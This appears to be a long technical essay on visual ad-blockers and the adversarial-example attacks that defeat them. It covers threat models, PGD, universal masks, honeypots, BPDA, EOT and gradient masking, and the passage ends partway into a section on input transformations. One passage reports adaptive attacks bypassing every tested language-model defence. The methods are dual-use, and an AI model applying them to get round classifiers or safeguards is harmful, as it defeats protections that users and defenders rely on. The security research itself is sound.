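# Defending visual ad-blockers against adversarial examples, and whether the defences survive adaptive attacks

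## How visual ad-blockers work and how adversarial examples fool them

A visual ad-blocker, also called a perceptual ad-blocker, is a program that identifies advertisements on a web page by their appearance and hides them. It usually runs inside the browser, and recent versions use a neural network trained on thousands of labelled pictures to recognise ads. Publishers and advertising networks lose revenue when ads are hidden, so they have a reason to fool the network. One way to do this is with an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. On an ad, the change can be too faint for a person to notice. Computer scientists have proposed many defences for image classifiers, but it is an open question whether any of them still works for ad-blocking when the attacker knows about it.

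### From filter lists to appearance

Most ad-blockers work from filter lists, long sets of rules that volunteers keep up to date, and never look at the page itself. *Beyond Filter Lists*, by AdGuard, which makes ad-blocking software, still places these lists at the core of every ad-blocker. When the browser requests a file, the blocker checks the request against its rules and drops it if one matches (*Privacy vs. Profit*, 2025). Other rules hide parts of the page by their name in the page's code. For example, one rule in EasyList, the most prominent list, hides any container with the identifier "Ad3Right", and another blocks any request whose address contains ".com/doubleclick/".

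Names and addresses are easy to change, so the lists must be updated constantly. Storey, Reisman and colleagues (2017), in *The Future of Ad Blocking*, counted about 8,000 revisions to EasyList in 2015 alone, which added some 21,600 rules and removed about 10,000. Sometimes updating the lists is not enough. Facebook began to disguise its ads in August 2016, and eventually the outer container of an ad in the news feed looked the same in code as that of an ordinary post, with every difference inside it. Adblock Plus, a popular extension, still could not block those ads when Storey and colleagues wrote, because its rules could not select a container by its contents.

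Storey and colleagues proposed detecting ads by the disclosures that law and industry rules require. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission requires that consumers can clearly recognise a paid advertisement as one, and two European directives impose similar duties. Industry rules also require many ads to carry a small icon called AdChoices, usually in the top right corner. An ad-blocker that ignores addresses and code and looks only for what a human reader would see can therefore rely on features that are harder to change. A publisher can evade a filter list by moving an ad to a new address, but Storey and colleagues argued that the industry would have to approve a new disclosure standard to evade a blocker that looks for disclosures.

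They measured a gap in their own argument. Of 173 ads on 20 news sites, 107 used AdChoices, but 37 carried no disclosure. They expected the share without disclosure to fall as the industry matured, and suggested that better computer vision might one day find ads with or without a label. They also foresaw that a publisher might distort the label, as a CAPTCHA does, so that people could read it but software could not. They argued that such tricks would make the page harder to use, for instance for blind readers who depend on screen-reading software. This holds only as long as fooling the software requires a noticeable change.

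### Three designs

*AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018) sorts visual ad-blockers by how finely they divide a page before classifying it. Element-based blockers examine individual items in the page's code, such as images. Frame-based blockers examine separate pictures of rendered content, and page-based blockers examine a screenshot of the whole page.

Ad-Highlighter, the extension that Storey and colleagues released in April 2017, is element-based. It collects the images on a page and compares each with templates of the AdChoices logo by average hashing. It shrinks the image to a fixed size, writes a 1 for every pixel brighter than the average and a 0 for every other, and declares a match if the resulting string is nearly the same as the template's. It can also use optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns pictures of text into text, to look for something close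 to the word "AdChoices". If it finds the logo, it treats the surrounding iframe, a page embedded in the page, as an ad. On Facebook it searches for the word "Sponsored" and a link to the site's page about ads. In Storey and colleagues' tests, it recognised all 50 Facebook ads in a sample, and on 453 iframes from news sites it raised 3 false alarms and missed 4 of the 212 AdChoices ads. However, it relies on the page's code to find images, and it failed on CNN's site, which kept several logos in one image file and used styling rules to show one at a time, an ordinary way to save space.

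Working on pixels after the browser has drawn them avoids that problem. Percival, the main frame-based system, does this inside the browser. In *PERCIVAL*, Din, Tigas and colleagues (2019) built it into Chromium, the open-source base of Google Chrome, and into Brave, a browser that already blocks ads by list. Percival intercepts practically every picture after the browser has decoded the file into pixels but before it shows them. It scales the picture to 224 by 224 pixels, passes it through the network and, if the network classifies it as an ad, wipes the pixels. It does not need a disclosure label, because the network learned from 63,000 images, half of them ads, which a crawler gathered over four months.

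The need for speed determined most of Percival's design. Its network is a cut-down version of SqueezeNet, a small image classifier. It takes up 1.76 MB on disk and classifies an image in 11 milliseconds. With Percival running, the median time to render a page rose by 178 milliseconds (4.55%) in Chromium and by 282 milliseconds (19%) in Brave with that browser's own blocking switched on. If the browser shows images first and classifies them in parallel, the delay nearly disappears, but an ad may appear briefly before it is removed.

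Percival matched EasyList's labels, after some manual correction, on 96.76% of 6,930 images from news sites. It did worse on Facebook, where it caught 70% of the ads over 35 days of normal browsing, and 78.4% of the images it blocked were ads. At those rates, on a visit with 100 pictures, about 16 of them ads, it would miss four or five ads and block three or four pictures that aren't ads. Percival also skips pictures smaller than 100 by 100 pixels, and because it classifies each picture separately, it can remove an ad's image but leave the caption behind.

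Sentinel, a project that Adblock Plus announced in 2018, is page-based. It takes a screenshot of the page and runs an object detector over it, a network that outputs boxes around the things it has learned to find. The detector, YOLOv3, proposes 10,647 boxes per image, each with a confidence between 0 and 1, and keeps those above 0.5. It never reads the page's code, so nothing in the code can mislead it. Adblock Plus did not release the network, and Din and colleagues judged it too large for ordinary devices, at more than 200 MB. Tramèr and colleagues therefore built and trained their own version of the design on 2,901 screenshots of news sites. Their version took about 650 milliseconds per screenshot on a desktop processor. When they mapped which pixels most influenced its output, those pixels lay more around the ads than in them. The network had learned where ads usually sit on a page, so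 it finds them differently from a human reader.

### What exists in 2025 and 2026

When Storey and colleagues published their idea, AdGuard's co-founder, Andrey Meshkov, placed it in "quite a distant future", according to AdGuard's *The future of adblocking*. Visual ad-blockers now exist, though few people use them. The most elaborate is probably Minus, a Chrome extension built on TheGarageDev's *Minus-v0.1*, a model with 450 million parameters that accepts images and text. The model takes up about 430 MB, roughly 240 times as much as Percival, and runs entirely on the user's graphics processor. The extension gives it images of page elements, iframes and video frames, asks whether each is an advertisement, and reads the probability it assigns to "Yes". The extension covers an iframe or ad slot when that probability reaches 0.60, but a bare image only when it reaches 0.88. TheGarageDev reports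 that Minus caught 98% of the ads in a test set of 999 web images, with 11 false alarms, and that 90 to 94% of what it covered during a month of live browsing was an ad. The developer reports no test with adversarial images.

Other extensions are more experimental. *AI AdBlocker (Experimental)* lets people write rules such as "product advertisement", which a vision model applies, either Google's Gemini Nano inside Chrome or a model elsewhere. Its Chrome Web Store page showed 159 users for a version from November 2025. The store's *Ad Detector Extension*, an academic prototype that looks for ads in YouTube videos, had three users. AdGuard also built prototypes, including one that analysed social media posts as images. AdGuard's prototypes all worked, but the company concluded in *Google's Gemini blocked billions of bad ads* that AI was not yet ready to replace filter lists.

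The same technique is much more widely used to detect scam pages. Microsoft's Edge browser includes a vision model that runs on the user's machine and looks for full-screen scams. According to Microsoft's *Protecting more Edge users with expanded Scareware blocker availability and real-time protection* (2025), it is now on by default on most Windows and Mac devices. *PP3D* (King, Ozen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar research system, a browser extension with a model of about 30 MB. The extension checks the page every five seconds and, if the page has visibly changed, classifies a screenshot and the text in it. It detects over 99% of scam pages at a false alarm rate of 1%.

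Rules that read a page's code still perform poorly, which was also the reason for moving to pixels in 2017. In *WebOverlay* (2026), a study of pop-ups and consent banners, such rules had an F1 score of only 44.4%. F1 combines the share of real overlays found with the share of findings that are correct. General models can also do part of the detection without special training. In *XBIDetective* (2025), one such model correctly judged whether website screenshots contained ads 86% of the time.

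### How a small change flips the answer

A digital image is a list x of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, here scaled from 0 to 1. An attacker adds a perturbation δ, another list of the same length, and x + δ is an adversarial example if the classifier gets x right and x + δ wrong. The attacker wants δ to be invisible, so its size must stay within a perturbation budget, commonly measured by one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. Screens show 256 levels of each colour, so researchers write this norm as a fraction of 255, and a budget of 2/255 lets every value change by at most two levels. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a budget in this norm allows a large change in a few places or a tiny one everywhere.

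It may seem odd that two levels out of 256 could matter to a program that recognises ads fairly well. A simple linear classifier shows where the power comes from. Suppose it multiplies every number in the image by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "ad" if the total is above zero. An image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colours contains 150,528 numbers. Let the weights have an average size of 0.001, some positive and some negative, so that no single number has much influence. The attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight by 2/255 and raises every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each of these changes pushes the total down by 2/255 times the size of the weight, and together they move it by

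150,528 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 1.18.

If such totals are converted into probabilities in the usual way, an ad that the classifier rated at 95% falls to about 85%, which would be below the 88% that Minus requires for a bare image. An ad at 76% falls just below 50%. Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect because the changes mostly cancel out. If all the weights have the same size, random changes of 2/255 typically move the total by about 0.003, nearly 400 times less than the attack does. A classifier can therefore be robust to ordinary noise and still be easy to attack. The attack's effect also grows with the number of pixels, as long as the weights keep their size.

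A deep network is not linear, but for small changes it behaves roughly as if it were, and the gradient takes over the role of the weights. The gradient is a list that gives, for each number in the image, how fast the output changes when that number goes up a little. Anyone who has the network's weights can compute it with the same software that trains networks. The attacker first writes down a loss L, a quantity that is low when the attack succeeds, such as the network's confidence that the picture is an ad. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method, then repeats two steps:

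1. Move the perturbation a short way in the direction that lowers the loss: δ becomes δ − α∇L(x + δ), where α is the step length and ∇L the gradient.
2. If δ now exceeds the budget, bring it back to the nearest permitted perturbation. For an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 this means cutting every entry off at plus or minus 2/255.

Computing the gradient afresh at every round lets the attack follow the curves of a network that is only roughly linear.

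This perturbation is designed for one image. An advertising network serves many images, on pages it has never seen, so a universal perturbation, a single δ that works on most inputs, is more useful to it. To make one, the attacker collects sample images and adjusts δ to lower the sum of their losses, L(x₁ + δ) + L(x₂ + δ) + …, with the same δ in every term. If the sample is varied enough, the perturbation tends to work on new images too.

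### The attacks on seven ad classifiers

Tramèr and colleagues applied these methods to seven visual classifiers, three element-based, three frame-based and one page-based. None had a defence, so the results are a baseline. The team collected 864 small images (41 of them AdChoices logos), 59 iframes (39 of them ads) and 20 screenshots (containing 30 ads in total) from ten large news sites. For the two detectors they had to build themselves, different authors trained and attacked the models, without communicating. The table shows how often each classifier erred without an attack, how much the attacker could change, and how often real ads then escaped detection.

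| Design | Classifier and what it looks for | Missed, no attack | False alarms, no attack | Permitted change | Evasion success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Element | Average hash, AdChoices logo | 3 of 41 | 3 of 824 | up to 3 empty rows or columns | 100% |
| Element | SIFT, logo with text | 0 of 17 | 2 of 824 | ℓ2 of 1.5 | 100% |
| Element | OCR, logo with text | 1 of 17 | 0 of 824 | ℓ2 of 2.0 | 100% |
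| Frame | YOLOv3, logo in an iframe | 5 of 29 | 0 of 20 | ℓ∞ of 4/255 | 100% |
| Frame | ResNet, ad in an iframe | 21 of 39 | 0 of 20 | ℓ∞ of 2/255 | 100% |
| Frame | Percival, large ad in an iframe | 3 of 33 | 2 of 7 | ℓ∞ of 2/255 | 100% |
| Page | YOLOv3, ads in a screenshot | 6 of 30 | 2 in all | universal masks (see below) | 95–100% |

The samples are small, and a perfect attack score means less for some rows than for others, because the ResNet, a large image classifier, missed more than half of the ads before any attack. But Percival found 30 of 33 large ads in the clean test, and a change of two levels per pixel was enough to hide them.

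The older techniques needed their own attacks. Average hashing ignores faint noise, which rarely pushes a pixel across the average brightness, but it is sensitive to position. Adding up to three transparent rows or columns at the edge of the logo made it fail without changing what the user sees. SIFT compares distinctive points, such as corners, with those of a template. It isn't trained on data, so it has no training loss for an attack to use. The attackers instead scored how well the points matched, tried small changes to the image, and kept moving in the direction that lowered the score. OCR was also fragile. In one demonstration, Ad-Highlighter's text recognition misread a perturbed image of the word "Sponsored" as "8parisared".

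The page-based detector was harder to attack because no attacker controls the whole screenshot. A publisher cannot alter the inside of an ad served by another company, the advertising network cannot alter the page around it, and neither knows in advance what the other will supply. A publisher can still attack the detector by covering the entire page with a nearly transparent overlay. Tramèr and colleagues built one from a 20 KB image tile, which they repeated across the page with ordinary styling rules and set to let mouse clicks through. At 99% transparency, the overlay can change a pixel by at most 1% of its range, or about 2.6/255. They optimised the tile on 200 screenshots of news sites. Their loss adds up how far the confidence of each of the detector's 10,647 boxes exceeds a value slightly below the 0.5 threshold, so it reaches zero only when the detector has no boxes left to report.

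The mask hid every ad on the 20 test screenshots, which came from sites not used to make the tile. It also kept working in Chrome when the page was scrolled or the window resized. Twenty successes out of twenty are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 86%, and the screenshots came in pairs from ten sites, so the exact rate is uncertain. That uncertainty hardly matters to a publisher, since any site could copy the same file for free. A second version of the mask made the detector draw many false boxes, so that on every site it either marked absurdly large areas as ads or missed the real ones.

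Ad-blockers might learn to look for such overlays, so the attackers also tried a less conspicuous perturbation on a single site, the BBC's sports pages. They perturbed only a strip of white background just below the ad, 40 by 1,020 pixels, by at most 3/255, and the detector missed the ad every time. An object detector uses the whole image to place each box, so changing pixels in one place can affect what it detects elsewhere. For the same reason, one user's post can get another user's post blocked.

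The advertising network, by contrast, can change only its ads. Tramèr and colleagues found it hard to make a single perturbation for all ads on all websites, because the detector relies so much on page layout. They did make one mask, of at most 4/255, that worked for ads across the BBC's pages, but they give its success rate as 95% in their table of results and 100% in the text. The test set had 20 screenshots, so if they counted by screenshot, the difference is one page.

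These attacks are all evasion, in which a real ad gets through, but publishers can also use the reverse error. A honeypot is harmless content that an ad-blocker will remove by mistake. A script on the page then checks whether that content has gone. If it has, the publisher knows that a blocker is running and can ask the user to switch it off or refuse to show the article. Tramèr and colleagues built a page footer that triggered the page-based detector on 19 of the 20 test screenshots, and a subtler patch in the header of BBC pages that worked on all of them. To test Percival, they put both kinds of attack on one page and opened it in the modified browser. Percival correctly removed two ordinary ads, but it displayed a third ad that carried a perturbation and blocked two plain boxes that contained no ad.

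## Who attacks an ad-blocker, and what makes an attack adaptive

The seven classifiers that Tramèr and colleagues attacked had no defence. How much a defence could help depends on who the attackers are, what they can change on a page, how much they know, and how hard its testers try to break it.

### What each party controls and wants

A publisher owns the site and reserves part of its layout for ads. It usually hands that space to an ad network, which fills it with advertisers' images. A threat model is a description of what attackers want, know and can do. Tramèr and colleagues based theirs on publishers, ad networks, advertisers and ordinary users who post content.

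The publisher has the most control. It writes the page's code, styling rules and scripts, so it can change everything except the inside of an ad frame that comes from another company. It wants the ads to appear and often wants to know which visitors block them. The ad network controls the inside of the frame, including the AdChoices logo, and wants its ads to get past ad-blockers on every site it serves. An advertiser controls only its own image. Facebook is both publisher and ad network, so it can alter the ad and everything around it.

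Tramèr and colleagues assume that publishers and ad networks obey advertising rules and avoid harming their visitors. They do not assume this of advertisers, some of whom have used ad networks to spread malware, or of ordinary users. Ordinary users gain nothing from ads, but an ad-blocker can let them interfere with other users' content. Browsers normally prevent such interference, but an ad-blocker may alter anything on the page, so one user's perturbed picture can make a page-based ad-blocker hide another user's post. Din and colleagues point out that Percival is immune to this attack because it judges pictures one at a time.

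Another attack of this kind failed only by luck. Ad-Highlighter clicks links labelled "Sponsored" to see whether they lead to Facebook's page about ads. Tramèr and colleagues posted a link to a web page titled "Sponsored", and Ad-Highlighter clicked it. Facebook routes such links through a redirect that Ad-Highlighter could not follow. Without that redirect, any Facebook user could have made other people's browsers send requests to a site of the attacker's choice.

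### Is this the worst setting for a classifier?

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that visual ad-blockers face "essentially the worst threat model for visual classifiers". They give four reasons: attackers have access to the classifier, they can prepare attacks in advance, they benefit from both false positives and false negatives, and the ad-blocker must run in real time on the user's device. All four reasons are largely right, but each has exceptions.

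**Attackers have the classifier.** Anyone who installs an ad-blocker can copy its network, and Din and colleagues accept that running Percival in the browser gives attackers white-box access. Keeping the design secret would not be a sound defence either, because security engineers follow Kerckhoffs' principle that a system should remain secure even when its opponents know everything about it except a small secret, such as an encryption key. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) add in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that this secret must be easy to replace and impossible to extract. The network's weights can't be the secret because every user downloads them, but random numbers that the ad-blocker draws afresh for each image can be.

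**Attackers can prepare in advance.** An attacker can run thousands of optimisation steps, test the result on a private copy of the ad-blocker, and publish only what works. The attacker doesn't know which visitors use an ad-blocker, but can serve the perturbed page to everyone. Screen sizes differ, but a script can read the window size and load a matching perturbation. Content that other parties supply is harder to prepare for, so against the page-based detector, preparation helps an ad network less than it helps a publisher.

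**Attackers gain from both missed ads and false positives.** An ad-blocker made more aggressive to catch perturbed ads is also easier to trigger with a honeypot. Knowing that someone has tampered with an image therefore doesn't settle whether to block it, since it could be a disguised ad or a honeypot. Programs that solve CAPTCHAs also have to read distorted text, and they often succeed. But unlike an ad-blocker's attackers, CAPTCHA designers cannot inspect the programs they are trying to defeat, and they have no use for false positives.

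Publishers already use bait against ordinary ad-blockers. Tramèr and colleagues cite a figure of 30% of the 10,000 most popular sites, while *Agentic AI* (2026) reports that about 6 to 7% of high-traffic sites use tools from specialist vendors. However, bait works only if the page's script can detect that it has been removed. A visual ad-blocker does not interfere with requests, so the publisher's server cannot detect the blocking. If the ad-blocker is built into the browser, it can hide an ad on the screen without changing the page's code, so the script cannot detect the blocking either. Most ad-blockers are extensions, which have to alter the page. They can try to replace the functions that scripts use to inspect it, but Tramèr and colleagues list several ways around this, such as creating a new iframe and taking a fresh copy of the function from there. False positives are therefore a greater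 danger to extensions than to browsers with built-in blocking, although either may remove content that the user wanted.

**The ad-blocker must answer in real time.** At Percival's speed, a defence that ran the network 100 times would need 1.1 seconds per image, or nearly two minutes for a page with 100 images if it handled them one by one. Din and colleagues eased this limit by classifying in parallel, which cut the delay before the first meaningful content from 120 milliseconds to 6 on a test page with 100 images in Chromium. Minus also shows that some users' machines can now run far larger models. But the attacker has no deadline and needs to compute a universal perturbation only once.

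### Do the attackers' own constraints help?

Tramèr and colleagues say their attacks do not break the rules that ads must be recognisable, because users can't see the changes. This is computer scientists' interpretation, not a court's, but it follows from what the rules protect. A publisher may not remove the word "Sponsored", but it can perturb its pixels as long as people can still read it. Publishers also have few alternatives under the law, at least in Germany, where courts held ad-blocking itself to be lawful, according to *Agentic AI*.

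Attackers keep perturbations small to avoid annoying users. Some researchers have criticised the study of tiny perturbations as unrealistic, since many real attackers can submit any image they like. Tramèr and colleagues reply that ad-blocking is an exception, because an ad network has to show a particular ad and wants it to look as its client designed it.

Large publishers, however, are willing to annoy their users a good deal. Facebook has hidden fake ad labels inside ordinary posts, so that ad-blockers remove the posts and break the site for their users. YouTube's help page warns that it may stop playback for people who block ads, according to the Swedish website Adblock (2026). *YouTube viewers report aggressive new ad surge. Are you affected?* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes complaints about three ads in a row, and TechRadar's *YouTube Premium celebrates a record 150 million subscribers*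 reports similar complaints alongside record numbers of paying customers. Such a publisher could use perturbations that people notice, or it could skip adversarial examples and refuse to play the video.

Cruder tricks can also work. Advertisers who want to get forbidden ads past a platform's review blur images or swap words for others that sound the same. In *ARGUS* (2026), the share of violations that an ordinary fine-tuned model found fell from 71.1% to 44.0% on a test set of 2,000 ads with such tricks. Passing tests with tiny perturbations is therefore a minimum requirement. Carlini and colleagues argue that a classifier that fails them will almost certainly fail against attackers who have more freedom.

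### What makes an attack adaptive

In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack with full knowledge of the defence and optimises it against the defended system. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) adds that only the threat model may restrict the attack. The attacker must stay within the perturbation budget and cannot see random numbers in advance, but may otherwise exploit anything.

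Suppose an ad-blocker smooths every image before classifying it. An adaptive attacker includes the smoothing in the optimisation, so that the perturbation survives it. Running PGD on the classifier alone for 1,000 steps instead of 100 makes an attack stronger but not adaptive, because it still ignores the smoothing. A transfer attack is built on a different model and works only if the two models share weaknesses. A transfer attack can also be adaptive. Sometimes the best adaptive attack is built on a copy of the defended system with one troublesome part removed, then transferred to the original.

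Even a test designed from the attacker's point of view may not be adaptive. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026) describes detectors for ads that chatbots insert into their answers. The researchers made nine new test sets by changing the prompt, the language model that wrote the ads, or both, and they wrote the prompts as an advertiser trying to avoid detection would. But they did not optimise the ads against the detectors, so the experiment measures how well the detectors handle varied ads, and a determined attacker could do more to evade them.

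### Gradient masking

PGD follows the gradient to find adversarial examples. A defence masks the gradient if following it no longer leads to adversarial examples, even though they still exist. PGD then fails, and the classifier looks robust. Athalye and colleagues identify three causes: steps with no useful gradient, such as rounding; random choices that change the gradient from one run to the next; and very long computations, in which the gradient can shrink to almost nothing or become extremely large.

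Masking can also happen by accident, for example in classifiers with only two classes, such as "ad" and "not an ad". Such a network converts a total score into a confidence p, whose gradient is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the total. If the total is high enough, the computer rounds p to exactly 1, and the gradient becomes zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients of this kind in undefended networks that classify images from paper ballots. Attacks worked again once the researchers changed the loss.

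### BPDA: attacking through a step that has no gradient

A defended system computes f(g(x)), where x is the image, g is the step that the defence applies to it, and f is the classifier. If g rounds every value to the nearest tenth, then 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 all become 0.5, so the slope of g is zero almost everywhere, and so is the gradient of the whole system. The image is still open to attack, because raising a value from 0.545 to 0.551 is within a budget of 2/255 and changes the rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6. The attacker only needs to know which values to raise and which to lower.

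Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, supplies this information. Because g(x) is close to x, the attacker pretends that the slope of g is 1:

∇ₓL(f(g(x))) ≈ ∇_zL(f(z)), evaluated at z = g(x).

Each round of the attack has four steps:

1. Apply the real g to the perturbed image x + δ, and call the result z.
2. Run the classifier on z and compute the loss.
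3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to z, which involves only the classifier.
4. Update δ with this gradient, as if z and x + δ were the same image, and bring δ back within the budget.

The approximation affects only the direction of the search. The attacker still tests every perturbation on the real defence, so a success is genuine. If g changes the image too much for the approximation to work, the attacker can use the slope of a smooth function that behaves like g. Athalye and colleagues found that this function should replace g only on the backward pass, when the software computes the gradient, because replacing g on the forward pass too made the attack far weaker or useless.

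They used BPDA against thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each colour value into a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its developers had reported 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). BPDA cut this to 1% with half that budget and to 0% with the full budget.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) warn in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that BPDA needs a function that is already almost differentiable. One defence they studied counts how many steps it takes to turn an image into an adversarial example. They beat it without BPDA by blending the original image with a successful adversarial example and searching for a mixture that passed the defence's checks.

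### EOT: averaging over random choices

If a defence makes random choices r, each run amounts to a slightly different classifier f_r. A perturbation that the attacker optimises for one run may fail on the next. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) lowers the average loss over all the choices instead, and estimates its gradient from a sample:

∇ₓE_r[L(f_r(x))] = E_r[∇ₓL(f_r(x))] ≈ (1/n) · [∇ₓL(f_r₁(x)) + … + ∇ₓL(f_rₙ(x))].

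At each step, the attacker draws n random settings for the defence, computes a gradient for each, and uses the average to update the perturbation. The attacker has to know how the defence draws its random numbers, but not which ones will come up. The universal mask in the last section used the same method, but summed over 200 screenshots instead of the defence's random choices. Random error in the average shrinks with the square root of n, so 100 draws reduce it to a tenth of the error from a single draw. They also take 100 times as much computation, but an attacker who works offline has time for that.

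One example is stochastic activation pruning, a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network. Its developers had tested it with an attack that takes a single step along the gradient. Athalye and colleagues took many steps and averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each one, which cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% with a perturbation budget of 0.031. An attacker can combine EOT with BPDA when a defence is random and also contains operations without a gradient.

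### Checks that expose a weak evaluation

An attack can fail because the defence is good or because the attack is bad. To detect a bad attack, Athalye et al. and Carlini et al. recommend checking for results that a working attack could not produce.

An adaptive attack should do at least as well as a plain one, since an attacker who knows the defence can always fall back on the plain attack. Similarly, a white-box attack should beat a transfer attack, and a multi-step attack should beat a single-step one. Thermometer encoding's developers missed a sign that their white-box attack was weak. They combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy against that attack, but only 67% against examples transferred from another model. BPDA cut accuracy to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

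An attack's success rate should also rise with its perturbation budget and reach 100% when the budget is unlimited. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If accuracy stays high at that budget, the attack is broken. If doubling the number of steps makes the attack much more successful, it was stopping too early.

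Robust accuracy also depends on how the results of different attacks are combined. Suppose one attack succeeds on images 1 to 30 in a set of 100, and another succeeds on images 31 to 60. Each attack alone leaves a robust accuracy of 70%, but a real attacker would use whichever works on a given image, so the true figure is at most 40%. For an ad-blocker, a tester would have to run all these checks twice, once for hidden ads and once for honeypots, because a defence may stop one attack and not the other.

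Carlini and colleagues stress that passing the checks proves nothing by itself. For example, *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports that attacks without gradients succeeded 18.7 to 31.5% of the time against a malware detector, and attacks with gradients 31.2 to 37.2%. Attacks with gradients are expected to succeed more often, and the paper treats this result as a sign of genuine robustness. But it shows only that the gradient attacks were not obviously broken, so a better one might still exist.

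### How the standard developed

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that had been presented as robust to white-box attacks or hard to evade. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers' new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training, and the attacks did not refute the claims made for them.

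Almost no defence papers tested adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In a 2020 survey, Tramèr and colleagues used known techniques to circumvent thirteen recent defences, most of which had come with adaptive tests. Some developers had reused an adaptive attack from an older defence without adjusting it to their own, and others had optimised the wrong loss. One defence had a separate detector for each class, and only the detector for the predicted class checked the classifier's answer. The developers' attack tried to fool the detectors for all the wrong classes at once. Targeting one class at a time reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11%. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for defences in general. A few of the defences also kept some robustness.

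They overstated the difficulty of automating adaptive attacks when they concluded that nobody can do it. The tool in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) assembles attacks from known parts. On 10 of 24 defences, it found clearly more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, a widely used set of standard attacks.

Testing with AutoAttack alone can still overestimate robustness. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, studied a defence that adds noise to an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. Under AutoAttack, it kept 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They plotted the loss around an image and found it full of spikes, a sign of gradient masking. They also altered the network so that every test image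 was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, and the original attack found it only 60% of the time. They then attacked a version of the defence that simply averaged the predictions, and used the resulting images against the full defence. This lowered accuracy to 32.6%. Adding EOT lowered it to 27.5%, and using more steps and a different loss lowered it to 11.3%.

Recent evaluations vary in how much of this they adopt. *Keep It Real* (2025) uses the checks well in a study of defences that compress an image and rebuild it. One defence resisted attacks that used its own gradients but failed against BPDA, so it had only masked its gradients. For another, attacks using the true gradients were the strongest or nearly so, which suggests real robustness, although at 16/255 a substitute gradient sometimes worked better. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*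 (2026) tests its defence with EOT and one other adaptive attack, and reports the result of whichever did more damage. But both attacks are general-purpose methods, and the 2020 survey had criticised reusing such methods. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, finds no single procedure that covers fixed defences, random defences, systems that combine images with text, and systems that act as agents.

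Researchers now apply the same standard to language models, with similar results. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites two studies of published defences. Adaptive attacks got past all eight defences tested in one study and all twelve in the other, mostly at high rates. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), which covers systems that look up documents before they answer, still takes its method from the 2018 and 2020 surveys.

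Attacks need checking as well. The first version of Zhang and colleagues' report contained a bug that made the perturbations up to ten times larger than the budget allowed, and one of the defence's developers found it. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the adversarial images to disk and measured them with a separate program.

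## Compressing, blurring or randomly altering the image before classification

The simplest way to defend a classifier is to change the image before classifying it. An input transformation such as compression, blur, added noise or cropping is meant to disturb a carefully computed perturbation more than it disturbs the picture. This suits an ad-blocker because most transformations take little time compared with running the network. Most also need no retraining, so a developer could put JPEG compression in front of Percival's network and leave its weights unchanged.

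### What each transformation does to a perturbation

JPEG compression splits an image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks and describes each block as a mixture of wave patterns, from broad to very fine. It divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. With a step of 10, strengths of 21 and 23 both decode to 20, so a perturbation that raised the strength from 21 to 23 disappears. The finest patterns usually get the largest steps because people hardly notice them, and adversarial perturbations often consist largely of fine patterns. A quality setting out of 100 controls the step sizes, and a lower setting makes them larger.

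Reducing the colour depth rounds the pixel values. Blurring averages each pixel with its neighbours, so nearby changes in opposite directions cancel out. Random noise, which the classifier usually tolerates, interferes with the perturbation. Resizing and cropping move the perturbation away from the positions the attacker computed it for.

In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017), Guo, Rana and colleagues compared several of these methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The simpler methods were reducing each colour to 3 bits (8 levels instead of 256), compressing the image at JPEG quality 75, and cropping 30 random squares from it, enlarging them and averaging the network's answers. Of the two more elaborate methods, total variance minimisation keeps a random half of the pixel values and fills in the rest as smoothly as possible.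 Image quilting rebuilds the picture from 5-by-5-pixel pieces of clean photographs, taken from a database of a million, so that none of the attacker's pixels remain.

Without a defence, the attacks fooled the network on nearly every image. Averaging the network's predictions over 30 crops restored accuracy to 40–60%, compared with at most 76% on clean images. The best defence, which also involved training networks on transformed images, stopped 60% of attacks by someone who had the network and 90% of transfer attacks. However, none of these attackers knew about the defence. Guo and colleagues expected their best methods to resist informed attackers too, because those methods are random and have no usable gradient. Using 30 crops also means running the network 30 times.

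### Attacking through a fixed transformation

An attacker who knows the transformation g lowers L(f(g(x + δ))) instead of L(f(x + δ)). Blur is the easiest transformation to attack because it has an exact gradient. For a linear classifier, blurring the image has the same effect as blurring the weights, so the defended system is still a linear classifier, but with smoother weights. The attacker follows the signs of those weights and gets a perturbation made of broad patches instead of fine speckle, which the blur leaves mostly intact.

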